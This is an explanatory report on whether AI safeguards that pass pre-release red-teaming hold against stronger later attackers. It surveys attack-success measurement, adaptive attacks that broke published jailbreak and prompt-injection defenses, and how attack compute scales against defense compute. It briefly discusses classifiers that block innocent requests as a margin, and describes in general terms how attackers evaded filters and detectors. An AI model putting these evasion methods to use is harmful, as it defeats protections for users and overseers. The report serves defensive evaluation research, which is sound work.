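# Do AI safeguards validated against today's attackers hold against stronger future ones?

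## Safeguards, attackers and what a robustness test establishes

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that answers questions, writes software and can carry out tasks by operating other programs. Some of these abilities are dangerous if misused, so developers add safeguards, which are measures intended to stop people from using or steering a model to cause harm. Before release, developers have people attack the safeguards, a practice known as red-teaming, and they base the decision to release partly on the results. The attackers who could do real damage mostly come after the test, and they may have more computing power, more time or better methods than the testers had. It is unclear how far safeguards that did well in testing will hold against these later attackers. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*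 (2026), from the AI policy research institute GovAI, concludes that the field has no accepted method even for judging whether present safeguards work.

### Kinds of safeguard

A harmless example can illustrate the safeguards used against dangerous misuse. Suppose a publisher offers readers an assistant built on a language model and wants it never to reveal the ending of a new detective novel. The publisher can leave the last chapter out of the training text so the model never learns who did it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists such filtering under "capability limitation". The publisher can also use refusal training, which teaches the model to decline questions about the ending. It can add classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models, one to block questions that ask who the culprit is and another to block answers that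 name him. It can require readers to prove their identity and close the accounts of those who keep trying to get the ending. It can also pay readers who report a trick that works, then retrain the assistant and the classifiers on that trick.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who uses everything on this list except data filtering, and who retrains every 24 hours. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, refusal training and classifiers are system safeguards, which apply to someone who already has access. Identity checks and bans are access safeguards, and the bounty and the retraining are maintenance safeguards.

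These measures can make a model less useful. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in 2026 that the cybersecurity classifiers on its model Fable 5 deliberately block some innocent requests as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. A wider margin stops more attacks but also turns away more honest users. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that, at the extreme, a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe but useless.

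### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and how testers count them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A reader who gets the assistant to name the culprit by asking for a page of the detective's diary has jailbroken it. If the same trick works for every forbidden topic, not only this novel, it is a universal jailbreak.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in text that the model will read on the user's behalf. In one experiment in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the attack had a harmless goal. It succeeded if the model dropped the user's task and printed a fixed phrase announcing that someone had hacked it. Real attackers try to obtain private data or make the model delete files or send messages.

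Testers usually report an attack success rate (ASR). If a tester tries to obtain the endings of 100 novels and gets 20, the ASR is 20 percent. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published ASRs are shares of goals reached, not shares of attacks that succeeded, and that studies allow different numbers of tries per goal. In one comparison, a new attack method scored 89 percent and an older one 31 percent on the same model. For each goal, the new method had picked the most promising of 392 responses, while the older method had produced only one.

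A person or a program must also judge which attacks succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and an automatic judge classifies 80 percent of the responses from each correctly. The measured rates are still 46 and 60 percent, because the judge misses successes on one system and counts failures as successes on the other. An ASR is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without the number of tries, the judge and the list of goals.

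Attackers also differ in what they can see. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute how each change to an input shifts the output. Anyone has this access to an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see what comes back. Nasr and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers who see the model's numerical scores for possible next words from those who see only the finished text. A reader typing questions into the publisher's website sees only the finished text, while a reader with a copy of the assistant at home could measure how close each rewording comes to producing the culprit's name.

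### What a failed attack shows

If one reader extracts the ending, the publisher's safeguards can fail, but a thousand unsuccessful attempts show only that those readers failed with the tricks they used. Herley (2016) gives the general reason in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. Calling a system secure means claiming that certain events will never happen, and nobody can observe that. The most a test can do to support such a claim is "fail to prove that the defense is broken", in the words of Nasr and colleagues.

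Herley applies the same reasoning to pessimists. The prediction that someone will break a system is also untestable unless it has a time limit, because no number of years without a successful attack refutes it. Herley reports having used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. So a useful claim that a system is or isn't robust needs limits.

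Security testers look for the worst case, while much other testing measures the average. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1 percent chance of revealing a failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. Attackers search for an input that causes a failure instead of choosing inputs at random, and once they find one they can reuse it and share it.

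The difference can be put in a formula. Let A be the set of attacks that a given attacker is able to find, and s(g, a) the chance that attack a achieves the forbidden goal g. The worst-case success rate is

R(A) = the average, over all goals g, of the largest s(g, a) for any a in A.

Carlini and colleagues define the robustness of image classifiers in much the same way, and note that computing the maximum exactly is usually intractable, so testers have to approximate it by attacking as well as they can. A red team therefore measures a lower bound on R. The definition also implies that, if the safeguard stays the same, enlarging A can raise R but cannot lower it.

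For image classifiers, researchers could at least set a boundary on A, for example by allowing an attacker to change each pixel only slightly. Rando and colleagues explain that text has no comparable boundary, because a language model should not produce harmful output, whatever the input. Attacks on a language model are therefore limited mainly by the attacker's resources, knowledge and imagination.

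### What testers should let the attacker know

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century Dutch cryptographer, held that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning, where they say a tester should assume that the attacker knows how the safeguard works. They allow a defender to keep small secrets if the defender can easily replace them after a leak and an attacker cannot work them out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a single fixed random quantity added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) say that testers should at least grant the attacker knowledge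 of the model's architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to send queries.

Secrecy about how a safeguard works slows real attackers down, but a leak can suddenly remove that protection. A test against uninformed attackers measures the combined effect of the safeguard and the secrecy. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests giving red teams full knowledge of the safeguards, among other advantages, to offset the greater effort a real attacker might make.

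The same concern separates static from adaptive tests. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, collected before the safeguard existed or without regard to it. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the particular safeguard under test. The publisher runs a static test by feeding its assistant last year's list of spoiler tricks. It runs an adaptive test by hiring a clever reader to study which questions the classifier lets through and build attacks from them.

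Static tests are easy to run and repeat, and the AI Security Institute accepts them as one kind of evidence among several, but they are weak evidence about a determined attacker. Carlini and colleagues observe that people developed and tuned the existing attacks against earlier defenses, so these attacks may fail against a new defense only because nobody has adjusted them to it. Developers may also have trained the safeguard on the attacks in the test or on similar ones. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break twelve published defenses, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

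### The form of a robustness claim

A checkable robustness claim has roughly this form: attackers with a budget of at most B, making at most N attempts, with skill S and access K, will achieve at most a share p of the goals in harm class H. Following Herley, one should also specify the period the claim covers.

Few public statements come close to this form. In June 2026, a US government directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which Anthropic published that month, said that government, outside and internal teams had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch, and that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. The table compares that statement with the worked example from Clymer and colleagues.

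| Term of the claim | Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer | Anthropic on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Under $30,000 | No figure |
| Attempts | No cap on number; the developer measures the time people need to evade the safeguards | Thousands of hours in total; no number of attempts |
| Skill | Novices in the field of harm | Kinds of tester, but no level of skill |
| Access | Use through the developer's service, with at least as much information as novices would have | No description |
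| Class of harm | Large-scale harm by one specified route | A wide range of cyber capabilities |
| Tolerated rate | Expected harm below a threshold T | None found so far; no rate for the future |

The Fable 5 finding is also limited to universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic acknowledged that every safeguard in the industry is open to less general ones. The company expected universal jailbreaks to be found eventually and did not present its finding as a guarantee. The Decoder quotes it as calling full robustness "probably impossible". The finding is informative as an account of a search, but a reader who treats it as a forecast has to guess most of the terms.

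Even the fuller example leaves "skill" ambiguous, because a person may know a great deal about computer intrusion and little about handling language models, or the reverse. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks scores the two kinds of expertise separately, and a careful claim would do the same. Clymer and colleagues do set a short time period. The developer they describe estimates risk one month ahead and commits to correcting any dangerous trend within that month.

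### From "it held" to "it will hold"

Concluding from a passed test that safeguards will hold in the future relies on several unstated assumptions. Two are that the judge scored the test correctly and that the system in use is the one the testers attacked. The second may not hold, since GovAI notes that developers may offer one model with different safeguards on different platforms. Even if both hold, the conclusion requires five more assumptions about later attackers, one for each component of attacker strength.

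1. They will not know the safeguard better, or have closer access to it, than the testers did. After release, however, a much larger pool of people probes the system and shares what it finds.
2. They will not search harder, i.e. spend more computing power on finding an attack. Nasr and colleagues refuse to count a safeguard as strong if a cluster of processors can defeat it in a day, and computing power is for sale.
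3. They will not try more often. Red teams are small, whereas Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.
4. They will not be more skilled. Clymer and colleagues make this an explicit condition of their safety case, which requires a red team more competent on average than the novices it stands in for. The condition is plausible for novices and much less so for experts, or for attackers who have a very capable AI system to help them.
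5. They will not invent methods that the testers lacked. Herley describes how a system can meet every goal its designers set and still fall to an attacker who steps outside their model of what attackers do.

Taken literally, all five are probably false over any long period, but the argument can still hold with weaker premises. If ten times as many attempts raised the success rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, a developer who could tolerate 1 percent would have little reason to worry about the increase. The argument therefore depends on how steeply success rises with each component and whether the components reinforce one another. For example, a skilled attacker presumably wastes fewer attempts, and a new method can make a hard search easy.

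A serious counterargument is that defenders grow stronger too. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any model deployed before it. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that keeps a red team at work after release, buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price is low enough for a novice to pay, and can restrict access if repairs fail. Alex Gaynor's *The worst truism in information security* objects to the saying that attackers need one vulnerability while defenders need to be perfect. The saying divides systems into secure and insecure, and by that standard hardly any large system would count as secure. A safeguard that people can break only narrowly, or at great expense, may still prevent most of the harm, which is how Anthropic described its own aim.

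This seems right, but it supports a different conclusion from the one the test was meant to support. In the formula, attackers increase A while defenders reduce s, and a test before release measures neither change. Confidence that safeguards will hold in the future then depends on how fast defenders find and repair weaknesses compared with how fast attackers improve, and a developer cannot make these repairs to a model whose parameters are already on other people's computers. The following sections examine the five premises in turn and compare defenders' gains with attackers' gains.

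## How adaptive attackers broke defenses that had passed their tests

Researchers can check the first premise, that later attackers will not know a safeguard better than its testers did. They take a published defense whose designers reported good results, study how it works and attack it again. The longest record of such retests is for image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as trucks and airplanes.

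### Image classifiers from 2017 to 2020

An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a classifier puts it in the wrong category. To make one, an attacker usually computes the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel shifts the classifier's scores, and uses it to change the picture in many small steps toward the wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, studied ten methods of detecting such pictures. They compared an attacker unaware of the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew the method but did not have the trained detector.

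Two of the detectors were neural networks trained to tell altered pictures from ordinary ones. On handwritten digits, they caught nearly all the pictures produced by two weak attacks and about 98 percent of those from a stronger attack that was not designed to evade them. An attacker who optimized against the classifier and the detector together succeeded every time, and had to alter the pictures only about 10 percent more. An attacker without access to the trained detector still succeeded 98 percent of the time, by developing the attack on a substitute trained on different data. The detectors had learned to spot the traces of existing attacks, and an attacker who knows this can avoid leaving them. Another detector worked only because the digits in the standard test collection have blank borders, where existing attacks left faint marks.

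The most resistant detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and rejected any picture whose classification varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed because the detector caught 60 percent of their pictures. A second attack, with a different mathematical objective, succeeded 98 percent of the time. On color photographs, it needed changes about five times as large as without the defense, but people still could not see them. If the researchers had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported that the defense was fairly good.

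*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* covers nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven looked robust because they made the gradient useless, for example by rounding pixel values or adding random changes to each picture. Misclassified pictures still existed close to the originals, but the standard search could no longer find them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation and averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The designers of one randomized defense had dismissed an attack across all its random choices as "computationally impossible", but that attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero. The remaining two defenses performed as their designers had claimed. Both used adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks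 and train the classifier on them, and the better one still classified 47 percent of pictures correctly under attack.

Almost no defense papers included an adaptive test in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Even so, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) weakened all thirteen recent defenses they selected, using only techniques already in the literature. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. One defense used a separate detector for each category to check the classifier's answer. The designers' test attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong categories, although it needed to fool only the one for the category the classifier had chosen. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defense to hold, but they cut its accuracy under attack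 from 30 to 11 percent by correcting the attack's objective.

The designers of these thirteen defenses knew them better than anyone, but their tests went wrong because they were not as good at turning that knowledge into attacks. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier papers were partly to blame, because they presented successful attacks without explaining how the attackers found them. They also concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since each needs tuning to its target.

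### Twelve defenses for language models

By 2025, language models could do some of that tuning. In October of that year, Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues released *The Attacker Moves Second*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They argued that language-model defenses were being tested less well than image defenses had been a decade earlier. Designers mostly relied on static tests, or ran a generic attack program with little computing power.

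All the attackers in the study repeatedly propose candidate attacks, score how close each comes to the goal, select the most promising, and update how they produce the next candidates. The gradient attacker, which needs white-box access, uses the same method on text that worked on images. Nasr and colleagues consider this method unreliable for text and used it against only one defense. Their reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model without safety training. They gave it the methods section of the paper on each defense. It wrote an attack, saw the response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds per session. A training algorithm then adjusted its parameters to make it write more attacks like the high-scoring ones.

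The search attacker keeps a pool of earlier attempts. A language model rewrites some of them, a second model rates the results from 1 to 10, and the best and most varied attempts stay in the pool. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. Automated attackers sometimes raised their scores without achieving the goal, for example by repeating a phrase many times, so the researchers checked all the attacks by hand.

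Many of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an assistant handling a user's messages, calendar and travel while an attacker plants instructions in the material the assistant reads. The table shows results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, alone and with each of seven defenses. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark. The query counts cover only scenarios in which the search attack succeeded.

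| Defense added | Family | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, search attack | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
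| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

Testing with a fixed attack could miss nearly all of a model's vulnerabilities. With no defense added, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed template in every scenario, but the search attack succeeded in 75 percent of them.

### Why each family failed

Prompting defenses add text to the model's instructions. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts of the input, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, because the designers reasoned that an injection works by distracting the model from its task. On one model, the fixed attack succeeded only 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting. Successful attackers presented the malicious action as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so extra emphasis on the user's request did not help.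 A third defense, RPO, adds wording optimized to make the model refuse known jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attacker defeated it 98 percent of the time and the gradient attacker 96 percent.

The second family consists of models trained on examples of attacks. The ASR against MetaSecAlign was 2 percent with AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96 percent with search. The reinforcement-learning attacker reached 100 percent against Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defense, and succeeded in every case tried against StruQ, a prompt injection defense, mostly by writing text that imitated the system's own instructions. Nasr and colleagues see the same limit here as in image classifiers. Training against a fixed set of attacks teaches a model to resist that set, and only training that keeps searching for new attacks has produced meaningful robustness, at least against the kind of attack it searches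 for.

Three of the four filters are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Google has not published how the fourth, Model Armor, works. Many successful injections looked like a company's routine rules for handling records. A filter strict enough to block them would also block a lot of harmless text. Protect AI and PIGuard had already cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74 to 39 percent.

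Secret-knowledge defenses depend on something the attacker supposedly does not know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has presumably taken control of it. The designers had reported that this method missed almost no attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker evaded it by redefining the user's task. The text then did not appear to have taken control, even though the main model was doing the attacker's task with over 80 percent accuracy.

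MELON runs the assistant twice, the second time with a harmless request for a summary in place of the user's request. An action that occurs in both runs must come from the text the assistant read, so MELON flags it. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a search attack given no information about this design still succeeded 76 percent of the time, because it happened to find text that triggered the harmful action only in the normal run. When given a full description of the design, the attack quickly found instructions that did not apply to summaries, and its success rate rose to 95 percent.

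### People and automated search

The competition and the search attack shared 29 scenarios. In each one, at least one participant succeeded, while the search attack succeeded in 69 percent of them. Nasr and colleagues point out that this comparison favors the humans, because many people attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75 percent, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it.

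A good individual attacker and the automated search of 2025 were therefore about equally strong, and much of the humans' lead came from having many different people try. This is discouraging for a developer with a small red team, because the public that attacks a released model is more like the competition's entrants than like that team. Nasr and colleagues ask designers to make new defenses easy for outsiders to test.

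### How much knowledge of the defense adds

The MELON result isolates the effect of the attacker's knowledge, which was 19 percentage points. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports larger effects. The researchers tested eight defenses on two agents, systems that use a model to operate other programs, built on the small open-weight models Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. Without a defense, plain injected instructions succeeded in 56 percent of cases on the first agent and 9 percent on the second. The researchers then used full access to the agent and the defense to optimize strings of text that would trigger the harmful action, and attached them to the instructions. These attacks succeeded more than 50 percent of the time against every defense tested on either agent. A filter that had flagged 61 percent of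 the plain injections flagged 1 percent of the new ones on one agent and 10 percent on the other.

For two defenses aimed specifically at optimized strings, Zhan and colleagues also tried strings optimized without regard to the defense. One defense rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, which includes most gibberish. Adapting the strings to this filter raised the ASR from 24 to 76 percent on the Vicuna agent and from 22 to 61 percent on the Llama agent. The other defense rewords incoming text to destroy such strings, and adapting to it raised the ASR from 53 to 79 percent on Vicuna and from 8 to 54 percent on Llama. Both kinds of string were heavily optimized with full access to the agent, so most of the increase probably comes from adapting to the defense.

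An attacker does not need this knowledge at the start. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another, and copies of themselves, in 945 contests across 21 scenarios. The attacking model had up to 15 attempts and could see its earlier attempts and the replies. On the first attempt, the attack success rate was 0 percent against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1 percent against Gemini. Within 15 attempts, it reached 7.9, 9.5 and 16.8 percent respectively, and it was still rising when the contests ended.

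Extra attempts alone do not explain this increase. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, all attackers had a limit of 15 attempts. Those who could see their previous attempts won 13 of 36 contests, compared with none of 36 for those who could not. The samples are small, and a true success rate of almost 10 percent could still produce no wins in 36, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. Attackers can learn a good deal about a safeguard from its replies, so keeping its design secret protects it less than a developer might hope.

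The same experiments suggest why old attacks make poor tests. When Jain and colleagues replayed input sequences that had already succeeded, 67 percent worked again on the same model but only 12 percent worked on a different one. A tester who reused one model's attacks on another would have missed most of what a live attacker could find.

### Objections

The first objection is that most of these results concern single defenses from academic papers, while companies combine several. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no combinations. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks got past detectors even in combination. They also placed filters in front of MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, which partly tests this objection. Adding PIGuard cut the search attack's success rate from 96 to 64 percent, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from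 73 to 38 percent. For image classifiers, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combined defenses gave little more protection against an adaptive attacker than their individual parts.

Adaptive attacks also broke models trained by large companies. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) reports harmful answers to all 50 of its test requests from models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3. On Llama 2, a standard prompt failed on every request. Random search for a better ending to the prompt raised success to about half, and starting the search from endings that had worked on easier requests raised it to 100 percent. For the Claude models, which do not reveal numerical scores, the researchers mostly used a feature that lets users write the beginning of the model's reply. Another target, R2D2,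 had been trained against a well-known automated attack but still fell to a different one. These results are strong evidence against relying on refusal training alone, but they come from models of 2023 and 2024 and do not show how well the layered safeguards that developers have since added will hold.

Another complaint is that the tests made attacks too easy. Zhan and colleagues gave their attacker the parameters of both the agent and the defense. In the AgentDojo tests, the search attacker saw each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker usually would not. Nasr and colleagues answer that they wanted to know whether the defenses work, not how much effort it takes to break them. *Obfuscated Gradients* argues more bluntly that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than a defense that takes one second.

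The budgets also mattered less than the objection implies. The search attacker could make 800 queries per scenario, but half of its successes came within 14 to 46 queries, depending on the defense in the table. The objection is stronger on feedback. Competition participants could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions, which many real attackers cannot do. But they did not see filter scores or know which defenses they faced, if any, and they beat every challenge.

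A defense may be worth having even if attackers eventually get through. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, describing detectors as a useful but limited component that stops unsophisticated attackers. The competition results support this for some defenses. With MELON in place, the share of submissions that fully succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1 to 0.4 percent. With Spotlighting, the share rose on several models, probably because of differences in who took part and how hard they tried. Jain and colleagues found that an extra paragraph of instructions, telling the model to distrust late additions that contradict earlier material, cut the attack success rate from 41 to 26 percent over six scenarios. Attacks based on invented authority stopped working in two scenarios, but attacks that extracted a stored password worked as often as before.

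Such gains matter more in practice when failed attempts have consequences for the attacker. PIGuard raised the median number of queries from 13 to 46, which is a real obstacle if an operator notices suspicious inputs and closes the account after the first few, but a small one if attackers can rehearse on their own account and send the victim only the version that works. Giving the defending model memory has a similar limit. In one of Jain and colleagues' experiments, the ASR fell from 57 to 31 percent when the model could remember earlier rounds, but an attacker who can open a new session for every attempt avoids that penalty.

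## What attackers and defenders each gain from more computing power

The second premise behind trusting a passed test is that later attackers will not search harder than the testers did. Computing power is the easiest component of attacker strength to measure, because researchers can count the arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations (FLOPs), that an attack performs. They can also count the FLOPs used to train a defense, and so compare what each side gains from the computing power it uses.

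### The exchange rate between attack and defense

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) was the first large public study of this comparison. It used two families of open-weight models. Pythia comes in ten sizes, from about 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. Qwen2.5 is newer and more capable, and the study used models from that family with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

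In six of the seven tasks, the model chooses between two labels. These tasks are to decide whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, whether two passwords match, which of two words is longer, which of two conversations shows the more helpful assistant, and which shows the more harmless one. An attack succeeds if the model mislabels a text it previously labeled correctly. The seventh task, used only for Qwen2.5, tests whether the model refuses harmful requests.

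All three attacks add a short string to the input. The simplest tries random strings. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses the model's parameters to estimate which changes to the string would help the attack most, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. BEAST builds the string one piece at a time without access to the parameters, keeping several promising versions at each step.

Howe and colleagues estimated compute with the standard approximations that reading a text takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) and training on it takes about 6. Attack compute is the amount used to attack one text. Defense compute covers both the search for attacks to train on and the training itself. Every attack has to run the model, so attacking a larger model always takes more compute. To compare models of different sizes fairly, they often divided these amounts by pretraining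 compute, the amount used to train the model originally.

Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with over 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to attack, and on word lengths, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models refused harmful requests more reliably under attack, probably because those versions had already received safety training.

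Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, the researchers generated 200 new attacks on the current model, mixed them with earlier attacks and ordinary texts, and trained the model on 1,000 examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to reach the same robustness.

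To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues fixed the ASR at 2 percent and estimated how much attack compute it takes to reach that rate after different amounts of adversarial training. With both axes logarithmic, the results for each model size follow a roughly straight line with a slope below 1. In symbols,

A = k × D^m, with m below 1,

where D is defense compute and A is the attack compute needed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that m is 0.5. A defender who doubles D then forces the attacker to spend only 41 percent more, and a hundredfold increase in D raises A only tenfold. If both sides double their spending, the ASR goes up. Attackers had this advantage at every model size in the study.

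Defenders' hope lies in k. Larger models move the whole line up and to the left, so the attacker needs more compute for a given amount of defense. A developer who enlarges the model while increasing adversarial training moves from one line to a higher one, and this combined path can be steeper than any single line. If the shift continues, attacks on sufficiently large models will eventually take more compute than the defense. Defenders also have an advantage that the slope doesn't capture, since they train once to cover every input, while A is the compute needed for a single successful input. However, an attacker with a universal jailbreak would not have to use that compute again each time.

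Defenders needed more computing power to offset an attacker's when the attack differed from the one used in training. Training against GCG did protect models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack. When the attacker inserted the attack string near the end of the text instead of at the very end, large models kept most of their protection, but smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no model reliably kept its protection.

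### How success rises with attack compute

Attack success rose smoothly with compute, both before and after adversarial training. Howe and colleagues describe the increase with a log-logit relation. If p is the ASR, the odds of success are p/(1 − p), and the logit is the logarithm of those odds. The relation is a straight line between the logit and the logarithm of attack compute C:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a × log(C) + b.

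Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the odds of a successful attack by the same factor. When success is rare, the odds nearly equal the ASR, so the ASR also grows as a power of compute. When the ASR is near 100 percent, the failure rate falls as a power of compute.

The table is an illustrative example that uses slopes chosen for easy arithmetic, not measured ones. The safeguard starts with an attack success rate (ASR) of 2 percent. In the middle column, the slope is one natural logit per tenfold increase in compute, so each tenfold increase multiplies the odds of a successful attack by about 2.7. In the last column, each tenfold increase multiplies the odds by 10.

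| Attack compute | ASR if odds grow 2.7-fold per step | ASR if odds grow tenfold per step |
|---|---|---|
| As in the test | 2% | 2% |
| 10 times | 5% | 17% |
| 100 times | 13% | 67% |
| 1,000 times | 29% | 95% |
| 10,000 times | 53% | 99.5% |

A test at a single budget would give the same result for both safeguards. With the gentler slope, doubling the compute raises the ASR only from 2 to about 2.7 percent, which many developers could tolerate. With the steeper slope, an attacker with a hundred times the testers' budget succeeds most of the time. To tell the two apart, testers have to attack at several budgets, and even then they have to assume the line stays straight beyond the largest budget they tried.

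Other researchers have fitted a different curve. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, compared four kinds of jailbreak on one FLOPs axis, across several model families and sizes. One kind optimizes a string mathematically. Another has a language model refine its own prompts, a third generates many candidates and selects among them, and the fourth mutates and recombines prompts as in biological evolution. They fitted a saturating exponential, a curve of the general form

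S = S_max × (1 − e^(−C/c)),

in which success S rises quickly at first and then levels off at S_max. The constant c sets how much compute the attacker needs to get close to that ceiling.

The two curves can look similar over the range that researchers test and still lead to very different forecasts. On a log-logit line with a positive slope, enough compute always brings the attack's success rate close to 100 percent. On a saturating curve, the success rate may level off well below that, after which more compute with the same method doesn't help. That ceiling is specific to the method and the model it is used against, so an attacker who reaches it can still switch methods.

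### Cheap attacks and expensive ones

How much attackers gain from more compute depends heavily on their method. Wang and colleagues found that prompt-based attacks tend to use compute most efficiently. Starting from the same point, prompt-based updates made more progress than optimization-based ones. Prompt-based attacks were also highly successful and stealthy. An attacker who can make a language model rewrite requests in ordinary prose therefore has little reason to use optimization instead.

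*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) measures how much compute three attacks need to succeed on half of 200 harmful requests. GCG needs the most, because each step tries 128 candidate strings. PAIR has another language model rewrite the prompt after each failure. JailBroken picks from eight ready-made templates. The table shows the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, in trillions of FLOPs, with at most ten steps per attack.

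| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | ASR within ten steps, smallest and largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 99%, 73% |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 99%, 97% |
| JailBroken | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 99%, 94% |

GCG needs 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, while the templates need only 2.8 times as much. The GCG search itself gets harder by less than 20-fold, because the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters and most of the extra compute goes to running it rather than to taking more steps.

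These results give less reason to expect defenders to gain the advantage as models grow. Howe and colleagues found that trend mainly with GCG, the attack whose compute requirements rise most with model size. The two studies are not directly comparable, since Ehghaghi and colleagues did not train the Qwen2.5 models against attacks. Still, a trend found with an attack that needs a lot of compute may not hold for one that needs little.

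Training against one kind of attack can even make another easier. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given additional safety training on adversarial prompts in natural language. The additional training cut PAIR's success rate from 98 to 75 percent but raised GCG's from 36 to 67 percent. Protection also varied with the type of harm, which an average over all harms would hide. For the version with additional training, succeeding on half the requests took about five times as much compute for harassment as for cybercrime.

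Attackers can also do the compute-intensive part of the work on a model they own. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, then used them against Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a model with secret parameters. The strings worked on 15 percent of requests. Success rose quickly over the first steps and then stopped rising, consistent with a saturating curve. Better strings or a better substitute model would have helped this attacker more than additional compute.

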